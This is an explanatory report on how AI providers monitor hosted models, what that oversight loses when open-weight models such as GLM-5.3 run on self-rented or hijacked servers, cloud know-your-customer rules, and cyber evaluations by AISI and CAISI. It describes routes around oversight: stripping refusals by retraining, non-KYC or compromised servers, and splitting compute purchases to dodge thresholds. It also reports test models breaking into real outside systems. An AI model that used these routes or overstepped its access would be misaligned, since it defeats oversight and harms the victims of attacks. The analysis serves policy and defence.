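# Open-weight AI models on unverified or hijacked servers: identity checks, monitoring and their limits

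## What an AI company sees, and what it stops seeing when anyone can run the model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are numbers that the developer adjusts during training. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes them as encoding what the model can do. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 753 billion weights. It uses about 40 billion of them for each token, or fragment of a word, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files, a program to load them and a computer with enough memory can run the model.

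"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open-source". De Gregorio notes that open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires releasing the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models keep back. The difference hardly matters for monitoring, because the weights are enough to run a trained model and produce output, which is called inference.

Most people who use AI use a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The weights stay on computers the company controls, and users send text (the prompt) to those computers and get an answer back. The company that offers this service is the model provider, and every prompt and answer passes through its systems. A compute provider sells the use of computers. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents servers, storage and networking and decides what software to run on them. A company can be both kinds of provider. Amazon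 Web Services, for example, rents out servers and also sells access to Claude. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and charges others to query it is also a model provider, even though it didn't train the model.

The distinction matters in practice because open-weight models are no longer weak. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a hosted model Anthropic released that February. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came closer still to the frontier. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use. GLM-5.3 lagged well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

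### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a user asks a hosted model for help with software that steals passwords from a company's network. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published enough about how they handle requests for a reader to follow this one from start to finish.

An AI company first sees a customer's account. In the data rules for its API, the interface through which customers' programs query its models, OpenAI lists account information, billing information and usage statistics among the data it collects, separate from the content of prompts and answers. The account gives the provider a claimed identity and a history of use. Payment usually leads to a bank or card company that keeps its own records. Neither the account nor the payment proves who is using the model, and providers differ in how thoroughly they check.

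The prompt reveals far more, because it states what the user wants and often includes the code so far and details of the target. When the model works as an agent, carrying out commands by itself, the exchange can record the attack step by step. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) catalogued 13,873 actions using such material from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the users had sought help developing attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network. The paper identified 30 separate techniques used by one espionage group that ran Claude largely autonomously.

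Automated classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse, examine the exchange as it happens. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks some requests at this stage, including ransomware development, and routes work that both attackers and defenders do through a programme for verified defenders. The classifier's score also becomes part of the record. But a classifier that judges one request at a time will miss an attacker who spreads the work across many requests that each look like ordinary programming.

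AI companies store logs mainly to detect misuse that shows only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards, which the provider can recognize only by looking at the requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* extends the argument to misuse that runs across several accounts, and to stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without knowing what normal traffic looks like.

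How long the logs last varies. OpenAI by default keeps prompts, responses and classifier outputs for up to 30 days. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, other companies' clouds included, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out. Consumer chats that its systems flag as violations can stay for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

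People read very few of the conversations users have with hosted models. By default, Anthropic employees cannot open retained conversations, but an automated flag can give access to a small set of approved reviewers, who confirm misuse and clear false alarms. For some business customers, the provider's staff cannot read the content at all, though automated screening continues. Under "zero data retention", OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that automatically looks for patterns across requests and lets OpenAI's staff see only what kind of activity triggered an alert and how severe it is. Anthropic announced a comparable option in September 2026, in which the customer can hold the logs and do the human review. It also let eligible customers use two of its newest models without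 retention until the option was ready.

If the provider concludes that a user has broken its rules, it can ban the account, and the user immediately loses access to the model. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. That total covers all kinds of violations, including use from unsupported countries, so it gives little idea of how many attackers were banned. A banned user may also return under another name.

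Finally, the provider can alert others to what it finds. US law obliges it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. For cyberattacks, Guru and colleagues describe a continuing exchange of technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. Stored records can also help identify victims who don't know they were harmed. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and found that its models had broken into real outside systems. It later found another case, notified everyone affected and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A search for victims of customer misuse would need the same kind of archive of customer traffic.

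### The same request on a server the user controls

Now the user downloads an open-weight model, rents a server from a compute provider, and puts the same question to the copy running there.

| Step | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Account | None with the model's developer; one with the compute provider, for the server |
| Payment | Goes to the compute provider, for machine time |
| Prompt | Travels only between the user and the rented server |
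| Classifier | Runs only if the user installs one |
| Stored log | Exists only if the user keeps it |
| Human review | Disappears |
| Ban | The developer has no account to close; the compute provider can shut the server down |
| Report | The developer has nothing to pass on; the compute provider has its customer records and whatever it can observe from outside the software |

OpenAI logs API traffic to its hosted models, but it also publishes two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, and tells users that it does not receive or process the data they send to copies they host themselves. It offers two companion models, gpt-oss-safeguard, that can do the classifier's job, but whoever runs the server decides whether to install them and writes the policy they apply. Anyone can report harmful output through an OpenAI web form, but they must first recognise which model produced it, which the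 recipient of a fraudulent email can rarely do.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard stays with the weights, so a copy on a rented server will still refuse some of them. But it is a weak barrier against someone who has the files. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their refusals. Often attackers don't need to retrain a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily the model could be persuaded to comply, as *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports.

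Z.ai said that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users and delayed publishing the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The screening and monitoring work when people use the model through Z.ai or another host willing to run them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it cannot control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public.

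When attackers run a model themselves, the public also learns less about how they use AI. Figures like those of Guru and colleagues exist because attackers typed their requests into a company's systems. Nobody can compile equivalent figures for people who run their own copies, so public knowledge is skewed towards attackers who chose a hosted service and got caught.

### Content, identity and the power to cut off

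The content of prompts, the identity of the user and the power to cut off access are better considered separately, because each can be lost without the others and different companies hold them. People debating open-weight models tend to treat them as one loss of "visibility".

A model provider can no longer see the content of prompts once inference moves to a machine that the user controls. For many users, this privacy is the attraction. "Your data's never leaving your servers," the researcher Nagle told MIT Sloan, correcting the belief that open models expose private data. A hospital may want that for its patients' records. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, goes further and presents such models as indispensable to activists who oppose authoritarian governments. No technical property of the weights limits this privacy to honest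 users, so a thief gets the same privacy as a dissident.

Whether a user can be identified does not depend on whether the model's weights are open. If someone rents a server under a verified name and runs GLM-5.3 on it, their prompts stay private, but the compute provider knows who they are, and investigators who trace an attack to that server can ask for the name. Conversely, if a thief uses a hosted model through another person's account, the company hosting the model sees every prompt under the wrong name. De Gregorio argues that open weights make attribution difficult because users can disable watermarks and keep their activity off the record. This is right about linking an attack to a particular model, but for linking it to a person, the compute provider's records can be more useful than anything the model's developer held.

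A developer permanently loses the power to cut off access on the day it releases a model's weights. OpenAI says in its gpt-oss model card that it can neither add safeguards later nor revoke access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same point in a July 2026 statement for the company, where he also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning open-weight models as a category. Anthropic sells hosted models and so has a commercial interest in how they compare with open-weight ones, but OpenAI, which released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, agrees that a developer can't revoke access after release.

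The compute provider can still turn off the machine. This is less effective than a ban from a hosted model, because the user can load another copy of the weights on another server and continue, after losing some time and perhaps some money. But it does help, particularly when an operation needs a lot of computing that is hard to replace quickly.

### What Western monitoring never covered

"Western monitoring" is shorthand for the logs, abuse detection and legal powers of AI companies, cloud companies and authorities in the United States and allied countries. The legal powers mostly work on records that companies already hold. Anthropic says it receives requests from police and governments for content, for other account records, and for disclosure in an emergency. A US agency can also ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, but that request alone does not oblige the company to hand anything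 over. Anthropic also says that in national security cases the government can seek content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and limited information about a user's identity through a national security letter. An agency that serves any of these on the developer of an open-weight model will get nothing useful about a copy running elsewhere.

The system was already incomplete before open weights, though. Logs never identified the person using a stolen account, and foreign model providers were always outside the system. Z.ai says it monitors what its model does, so somebody may well be watching a given request, but a Chinese company holds any resulting records and a US agency cannot simply demand them.

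Western monitoring never extended to privately owned hardware. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, with 117 billion parameters, fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a person who owns such a machine can run it without a model provider or a compute provider. Bigger models need much more memory, so many users rent hardware, which is why the compute provider's records matter.

An attacker who needs more computing power than they own, and doesn't want to rent it under their own name, has two main routes. The first is a non-KYC provider, which sells computing or model access without verifying who the customer is (KYC stands for "know your customer"). The provider has no verified name for the attacker, but it still takes their payment and can switch off the service if it is willing to. The second is compromised infrastructure, meaning servers or cloud accounts that the attacker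 uses without the owner's permission. The supplier may well have a verified name, but it is the victim's, and the attacker has no dealings with the supplier. The owner can end the access on discovering it. If the stolen account is for a hosted model, the prompts still pass through the model provider's systems, so the provider may still be able to see what the attacker asks, even though the attacker's identity is hidden.

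## How identity checks work for cloud computing and AI services

When someone runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the compute provider's customer records may be the only place where investigators can find a name, and they help only if the name is real. Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, in which a business identifies a customer, verifies that identity and keeps a record. The proposals for cloud computing closely follow the banks' version.

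### The banking model

In the United States, banks' duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act, which amended it in 2001. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) explains that these laws require a bank to identify its customers and the people behind corporate customers, assess how risky each one is, examine the riskier ones more closely, keep monitoring accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, enforces the rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets international standards that its members write into their own laws. It also lists countries with weak safeguards, so that banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with extra caution.

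The bank reporting rules took a long time to work. Regulators did not enforce them between 1972 and 1985, and most banks ignored them. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid attention split larger sums across several days or accounts. Lawyers call this structuring, and it is now a crime in itself. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

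### The steps, applied to someone renting a server

US cloud companies have no general duty to verify who rents their servers. The most detailed official plan to require this is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on 29 January 2024. The rule never took effect, but its text shows what each step of verification would involve. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

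A provider would first determine whether the customer is a "US person", because the rule would apply only to accounts in which foreigners have an interest. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners qualify, the provider would not have to do anything more. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to test a customer's claim to be a US person, but the exemption still gives foreign attackers an incentive to fake an American identity, because a convincing one would remove the account from the scheme altogether.

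**Collecting identity data.** Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would need:

- the person's full legal name, or every name under which a business trades;
- an address, and the locations from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction whose laws it falls under and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
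- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each use.

Payment details let investigators draw on the KYC checks that the card-issuing bank will have run on the cardholder. Unlike the other items on the list, internet addresses keep accumulating while the customer uses the account. They can show that the person logging in is probably not at the location given in the customer's paperwork.

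Under the proposal, a provider could verify a customer's identity by examining documents, by using other methods such as looking a company up in a government register, or by doing both. Whichever it chose, it would have to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. Its written procedures would have to cover when to refuse or close an account if it could not form that belief, and what the customer could do in the meantime.

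Providers can help detect crudely forged passports by checking them against the customer's address, payment source and login locations, since a forger has to make all of these agree. This works less well against a stolen but genuine identity, whose details already match. Even then, the customer record may contain useful information, because the attacker needs a working email address and a payment that clears.

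When the customer is a company, the provider also has to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The proposal counts anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the ownership interests. If five people own 20% each, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider has to work out who exercises substantial control.

Front companies exploit this step. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected some help from a FinCEN requirement, due to start in January 2024, that companies registered in the United States report who controls them. That help largely disappeared in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) reports that the Treasury intends to make this narrower approach final. Egan and Heim also argued that so few customers buy very large amounts of computing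 that officials could investigate them individually. That may well be true of the largest buyers, but nobody could investigate every small company that rents a server.

**Screening.** The provider compares the names it has found with official lists. The main US lists are the Treasury's list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with, and the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US technology. The 2024 proposal had no separate screening step, though US sanctions law applies to cloud companies anyway. Egan and Heim propose that providers report matches to the government. Screening depends heavily on the previous step, because a new front company will not be on any list and can be caught only if the provider knows who is behind it.

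A provider cannot investigate every customer equally carefully, so it sorts them by risk. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs including unclear funding, directors with ties to research institutions in a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, and a request for far more computing power than developers normally use for the most advanced models. Some of these would stand out in an order for thousands of chips, but a person renting one machine for a week with a plausible name and a working card would probably get the lightest checks.

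**Keeping records.** Under the proposal, a provider would keep the identity data, a copy or description of any document it relied on, the results of its checks and a record of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would keep these for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, far longer than OpenAI keeps prompts by default.

Stored identity documents are also a target for thieves and a risk for customers with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as political activists. The proposal partly addressed the risk of theft by requiring measures such as encryption and limiting access to employees who need it. These measures don't protect activists if the records are lawfully demanded, and the proposal accepted that loss of anonymity.

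Customers would have to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner, and the provider would periodically check that its information was still accurate. Without these steps, someone could open an account under a real name, pass every check and then sell the login.

Unlike banks, which report suspicious customers individually, cloud companies would mainly report on their own procedures under the Commerce proposal. Each company would submit a yearly certification describing how it verified customers and detected malicious activity, how many foreign accounts it had been unable to verify, and when it would close them. The company would generally keep customers' names to itself until an agency asked for them, except for customers who trained large AI models.

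### Executive Order 13984 and the proposed rule

The proposal goes back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order extended action under a national emergency that President Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015 (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, 2021). To address foreign hackers who rent American servers, it directed the Department of Commerce to write identification and record-keeping rules for infrastructure providers. The department asked for early comments that September in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). The proposal had little to do with AI at this stage.

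Egan and Heim made the case for a scheme aimed at AI, developing an idea that Microsoft had already put forward. They wanted full KYC only for customers whose use of computing passed a threshold, which they would measure in the total number of arithmetic operations. A provider can estimate that figure without looking at anything the customer is doing, because it bills by the hour for each chip:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

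A customer who rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could perform at most 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations. The real figure would be lower, since chips rarely run at full speed.

Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. At the time only a handful of models would have qualified, and their developers could easily afford the paperwork. Providers would get warnings as a customer approached the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%, and would cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. The government would review the threshold regularly and might have to lower it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing, or could raise it if society became better at coping with the risks.

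A developer could evade a threshold by dividing a project into pieces and buying computing for each from a different company, much as bank customers split transactions to stay under the $10,000 rule. Egan and Heim replied that large training runs are awkward to split because they work best on one cluster of chips with fast connections. They also wanted providers to share customer information, perhaps using cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two companies have in common, though they acknowledged that US antitrust law might restrict this.

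Egan and Heim's scheme covered training and explicitly left inference aside. They accepted that it would miss less advanced models that people could already use for malicious cyber activity. It would therefore do little to stop an attacker who only downloads and runs a finished model. However, they suggested combining the scheme with the 2021 order, so that all infrastructure customers would go through light checks and those above the threshold would go through thorough ones.

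Commerce's proposal also had two parts, but it divided them differently. US infrastructure providers would have to check the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials. There was no minimum amount of computing, so the checks would cover a foreigner who rented one server to run an open-weight model. Providers would also have to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have to include who the customer was, roughly how much computing the training involved and how the customer protected the weights.

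The text gave no figure for what counted as a large model, because Commerce planned to set the technical conditions in later interpretive rules. The text defined training very broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Retraining a large open-weight model to remove its refusals would fit that definition. A provider would have had to report such retraining only if it met Commerce's later conditions and the provider knew about it.

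When a foreign reseller rents American computing and sells it on, the US provider may know only the reseller. Each US provider would therefore have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, and give Commerce a reseller's written programme within ten days of a request. If a provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. The rule would not cover a foreign company that owns its servers and resells no American computing, even if that company skipped identity checks.

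The "special measures" were a stronger power. If Commerce found that a foreign person had a pattern of using or selling US infrastructure for cyberattacks, or that a country had significant numbers of such people, it could restrict or prohibit their accounts. Providers would not have to act until at least 180 days after the decision, and the decision would lapse after 365 days, so a measure would be in force for at most about six months unless Commerce extended it. Such a power might work against an established reseller, but an attacker who needs a server for only a week would be finished before it took effect.

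Industry objected to the proposed rule's cost and breadth. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* points out that the definition of infrastructure would include content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, which are very different from renting out AI chips. According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, some companies argued that they already had measures against abuse, and commenters warned that honest AI developers would switch to foreign providers to avoid the checks. Egan and Heim's answer to the cost objection, that only a few rich customers would be affected, does not apply to a rule that covers every foreign account.

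Providers could get an exemption from Commerce's identification requirements by running an approved programme to detect and respond to signs of abuse, such as suspicious identity evidence or unusual account activity. This would have suited companies that think they learn more from how an account behaves than from identity documents. But each exemption needed a finding by the Secretary of Commerce in consultation with other departments, which made the process burdensome for a small company.

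The training reports raised a different problem, because a provider often cannot tell what its customers are computing. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, a trade group for infrastructure companies, asked that providers be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would work for honest customers, but those with something to hide would presumably falsely certify their models.

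### What became of the rule

The rule has not entered the federal regulations. Commerce drafted it as a new subpart D of part 7 of title 15. In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the existing regulations in that part to part 791. On 16 July 2026, eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online code, shows four subparts in part 791. None of them concerns infrastructure providers, and subpart D is now about connected vehicles.

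The rule also does not seem to be a priority. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones as the bureau's most important planned actions. In November 2026 the bureau introduced customer checks for overseas data centres that use advanced US chips, but it used the export regulations and did not change part 791.

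Commerce does not appear to have formally withdrawn the rule either. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarises a 2026 edition of Commerce's regulatory agenda and does not list the rule among the completed or withdrawn items, although the summary is selective. In December 2026 the rule is probably still a proposal, neither finalised nor formally dropped. It has lost part of its legal basis, however, because the training reports rested on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The customer checks rest on Trump's own order of 2021, so a future Commerce Department could revive them more easily.

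### Checks by the model providers

Model providers have introduced identity checks without being legally required to, and they generally ask for more proof of identity when a model can do more damage. OpenAI began organisation verification for its API in April 2025. To use some of its most advanced models, a developer had to submit a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit made it harder for a banned customer to return quickly under a new company name, unless they used someone else's identity document.

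Cybersecurity needs a different kind of check because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams to face fewer obstacles in security work. Anthropic's programme for verified defenders and its vetting of organisations for Mythos 5 serve a similar purpose. Vetting goes further than KYC because the provider checks whether applicants have a good reason to look for flaws in other people's software, as well as who they are.

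A model provider can also compare what a customer said when applying with what the customer then asks for. If a company claims to test its own systems but its prompts keep describing another firm's network, the provider can see the mismatch. A compute provider cannot normally do this. Customers lose more privacy to a model provider's checks, because one company may end up holding both their passports and their prompts. The checks also give thieves a new target, because an account that has already passed vetting is worth more than an ordinary one.

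All of this applies only to hosted models. Someone who downloads the weights of GLM-5.3 does not have to show Z.ai anything.

### From an abuse report to a name

Suppose a manufacturer discovers that someone has broken into its network. Its logs show that the connections came from one internet address at 02:14 on 3 March. Public registers list a compute provider as the holder of the block of addresses that includes it. The manufacturer sends the provider an abuse report with the address, the time and the relevant logs.

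The provider looks up which customer's server was using the address at that moment. The time matters because cloud companies reassign addresses, so another customer may have had the same one an hour later. The search leads to an account. If the evidence is good enough, the provider can suspend the server right away, even without knowing who the customer is.

The manufacturer needs the provider's know-your-customer (KYC) file to link the account to a person. If the provider has followed something like the 2024 proposal, the file contains a verified name, a record of the identity document, the beneficial owners of any company involved, payment details and a login history. The provider would not normally give these to the manufacturer, but police can obtain them through legal process. If the account belongs to a reseller, the police have to make a second request, perhaps in another country,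 and the reseller may not have kept a file.

Sometimes the name belongs to someone whose identity or account the attacker stole. The login history may still point to a server at another company, where investigators can repeat the process. Each further step takes time and works only if that company kept records.

By this point the break-in has already happened. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks can prevent an attack if the provider rejects the customer or the attacker decides that giving a real name is too dangerous, but in a case like this one they mainly help investigators afterwards. That help is still valuable, because police can question or arrest a person, look for earlier victims and ask other providers whether they have had the same customer.

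The KYC file doesn't record what the customer asked a model, and it may not even show that the customer used one. The provider's billing records show what type of chip the rented machine had and how many hours the customer rented it. Egan and Heim note that it can be hard to tell from such information whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to stop even the provider from looking inside. An attacker who had GLM-5.3 write the malware and an attacker who wrote it by hand on a similar machine could leave identical KYC files. To tell them apart, the police would need the server's contents, which the attacker may have wiped before the abuse report arrived.

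## How much computing an attacker needs, compared with the thresholds in law

The newest US rule on renting AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, and it applies only when a data centre supplies a very large amount of computing power. It could stop an attacker from running an open-weight model only if the model needed a comparable amount.

### What a model needs to run

A computer that runs a model has to hold all the weights in fast memory close to its processors. How much memory that takes depends on the number of weights and on how many bits the computer uses to store each one. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, lists FP16, FP8 and FP4 as common formats, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. A byte has eight bits, so:

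memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights need 753 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 8 bits each. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB, and the later H200 has 141 GB. Both commonly come in servers of eight.

| Bits per weight | Memory for GLM-5.3's weights | Eight H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | Too small | Too small |
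| 8 | 753 GB | Too small | Large enough |
| 4 | 377 GB | Large enough | Large enough |

The computer also needs memory for intermediate results from the conversation so far, which it stores to avoid recomputing them for every new token. These results take up more memory as the conversation grows, and an agent working through a network can produce a very long conversation. With the model stored at 8 bits per weight, eight H200s would have about 375 GB left for these results.

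Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. This introduces rounding errors, so the model may perform worse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, which suggests that 8-bit storage has little effect on performance. It is less certain how well a 4-bit version would perform on a long hacking task, where small mistakes can add up.

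The amount of arithmetic depends on how many weights the model uses for each token. GLM-5.3 is a "mixture of experts": it contains many groups of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. Each of the roughly 40 billion active weights takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 80 billion operations. Using all 753 billion weights would require about 19 times as many. The design does not save memory, because the next token may need different groups.

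Memory speed usually limits inference before arithmetic speed does, as IFP explains. To produce one token, the server has to read the 40 billion active weights, or 40 GB at 8 bits each. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. Eight of them could therefore produce at most about 960 tokens per second in a single conversation, and a real server would be much slower because the chips also have to exchange results. A server can handle many conversations at once and share some of the reading between them, which helps a hosted service with thousands of users sell tokens cheaply. An attacker with a private server pays for the whole machine, even when it is idle.

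### What an attacker can do with such a model

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

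At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a frontier model for hacking.

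AISI concluded from both sets of tests that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. AISI has less confidence in the network results, because it used only a few networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated attacker also starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders, so the results probably overstate how well the models would do against a well-protected company. But a determined attacker might tune the open-weight models for the task, which AISI did not try to do.

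A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability, because closed models improved very quickly in early 2026. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it can turn them into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while the closed models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 38.1%, 40.7% and 57.2%. The closed models ran with their outer safeguards switched off so that CAISI could measure their full ability. An attacker using the public versions would have had to get past those safeguards.

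GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI stated a harmful purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. CAISI tested the model only by prompting it, without retraining.

AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it stronger than GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the US models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases. On "The Last Ones", K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed the entire attack in one of ten runs, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps. The institutes judged K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise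 systems" by itself once someone had given it initial access.

The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at building exploits may come from its training. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few good examples of exploits. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models may also slow the spread of hacking skills to open-weight ones, though other developers could give their models those skills in another way. GLM-5.3 has since come closer to the frontier, so the results for GLM-5.2 and K3 are better treated as a minimum for what attackers can now run.

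### What it costs

At the developers' advertised prices, the open-weight models cost much less than the closed models they matched. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

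These prices are for hosted models, though, and an attacker who pays Z.ai or DeepSeek for access also sends them the prompts. Running the model privately costs more for a single user. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that renting about 100 H100s costs around $10,000 a day. That is a little over $4 per chip per hour, or roughly $800 a day for an eight-chip server. H200s would probably cost somewhat more.

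At that rate, the $46 that AISI estimated for a full GLM-5.2 run would rent a private server for less than an hour and a half. A single agent would probably take much longer to get through 100 million tokens. An attacker can lower the cost per target by running several agents at once, or avoid the cost by using someone else's machines. Even at full price, a week's rental would cost about $5,600, which an established ransomware group could afford but is a lot for a curious teenager.

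### Eight chips or a hundred

People who disagree about the danger of open-weight models often have different amounts of hardware in mind. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe wrote that someone could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200s "in a warehouse somewhere", and he expected compressed versions to need less hardware. He did not show how he reached the figure, but it agrees with the memory calculation for GLM-5.3, whose 8-bit weights fit on eight H200s with memory left over.

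The week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert argued that spreading its abilities would take much more than a download, because an attacker would also need the software that lets the model use tools and enough chips to run it. The largest open-weight models at the time had around a trillion weights. Lambert guessed from Mythos Preview's price that it was about twice as large as the leading closed models before it, and used 8 trillion weights as an example. He estimated that a model of that size would need on the order of 100 H100s and might still be very slow.

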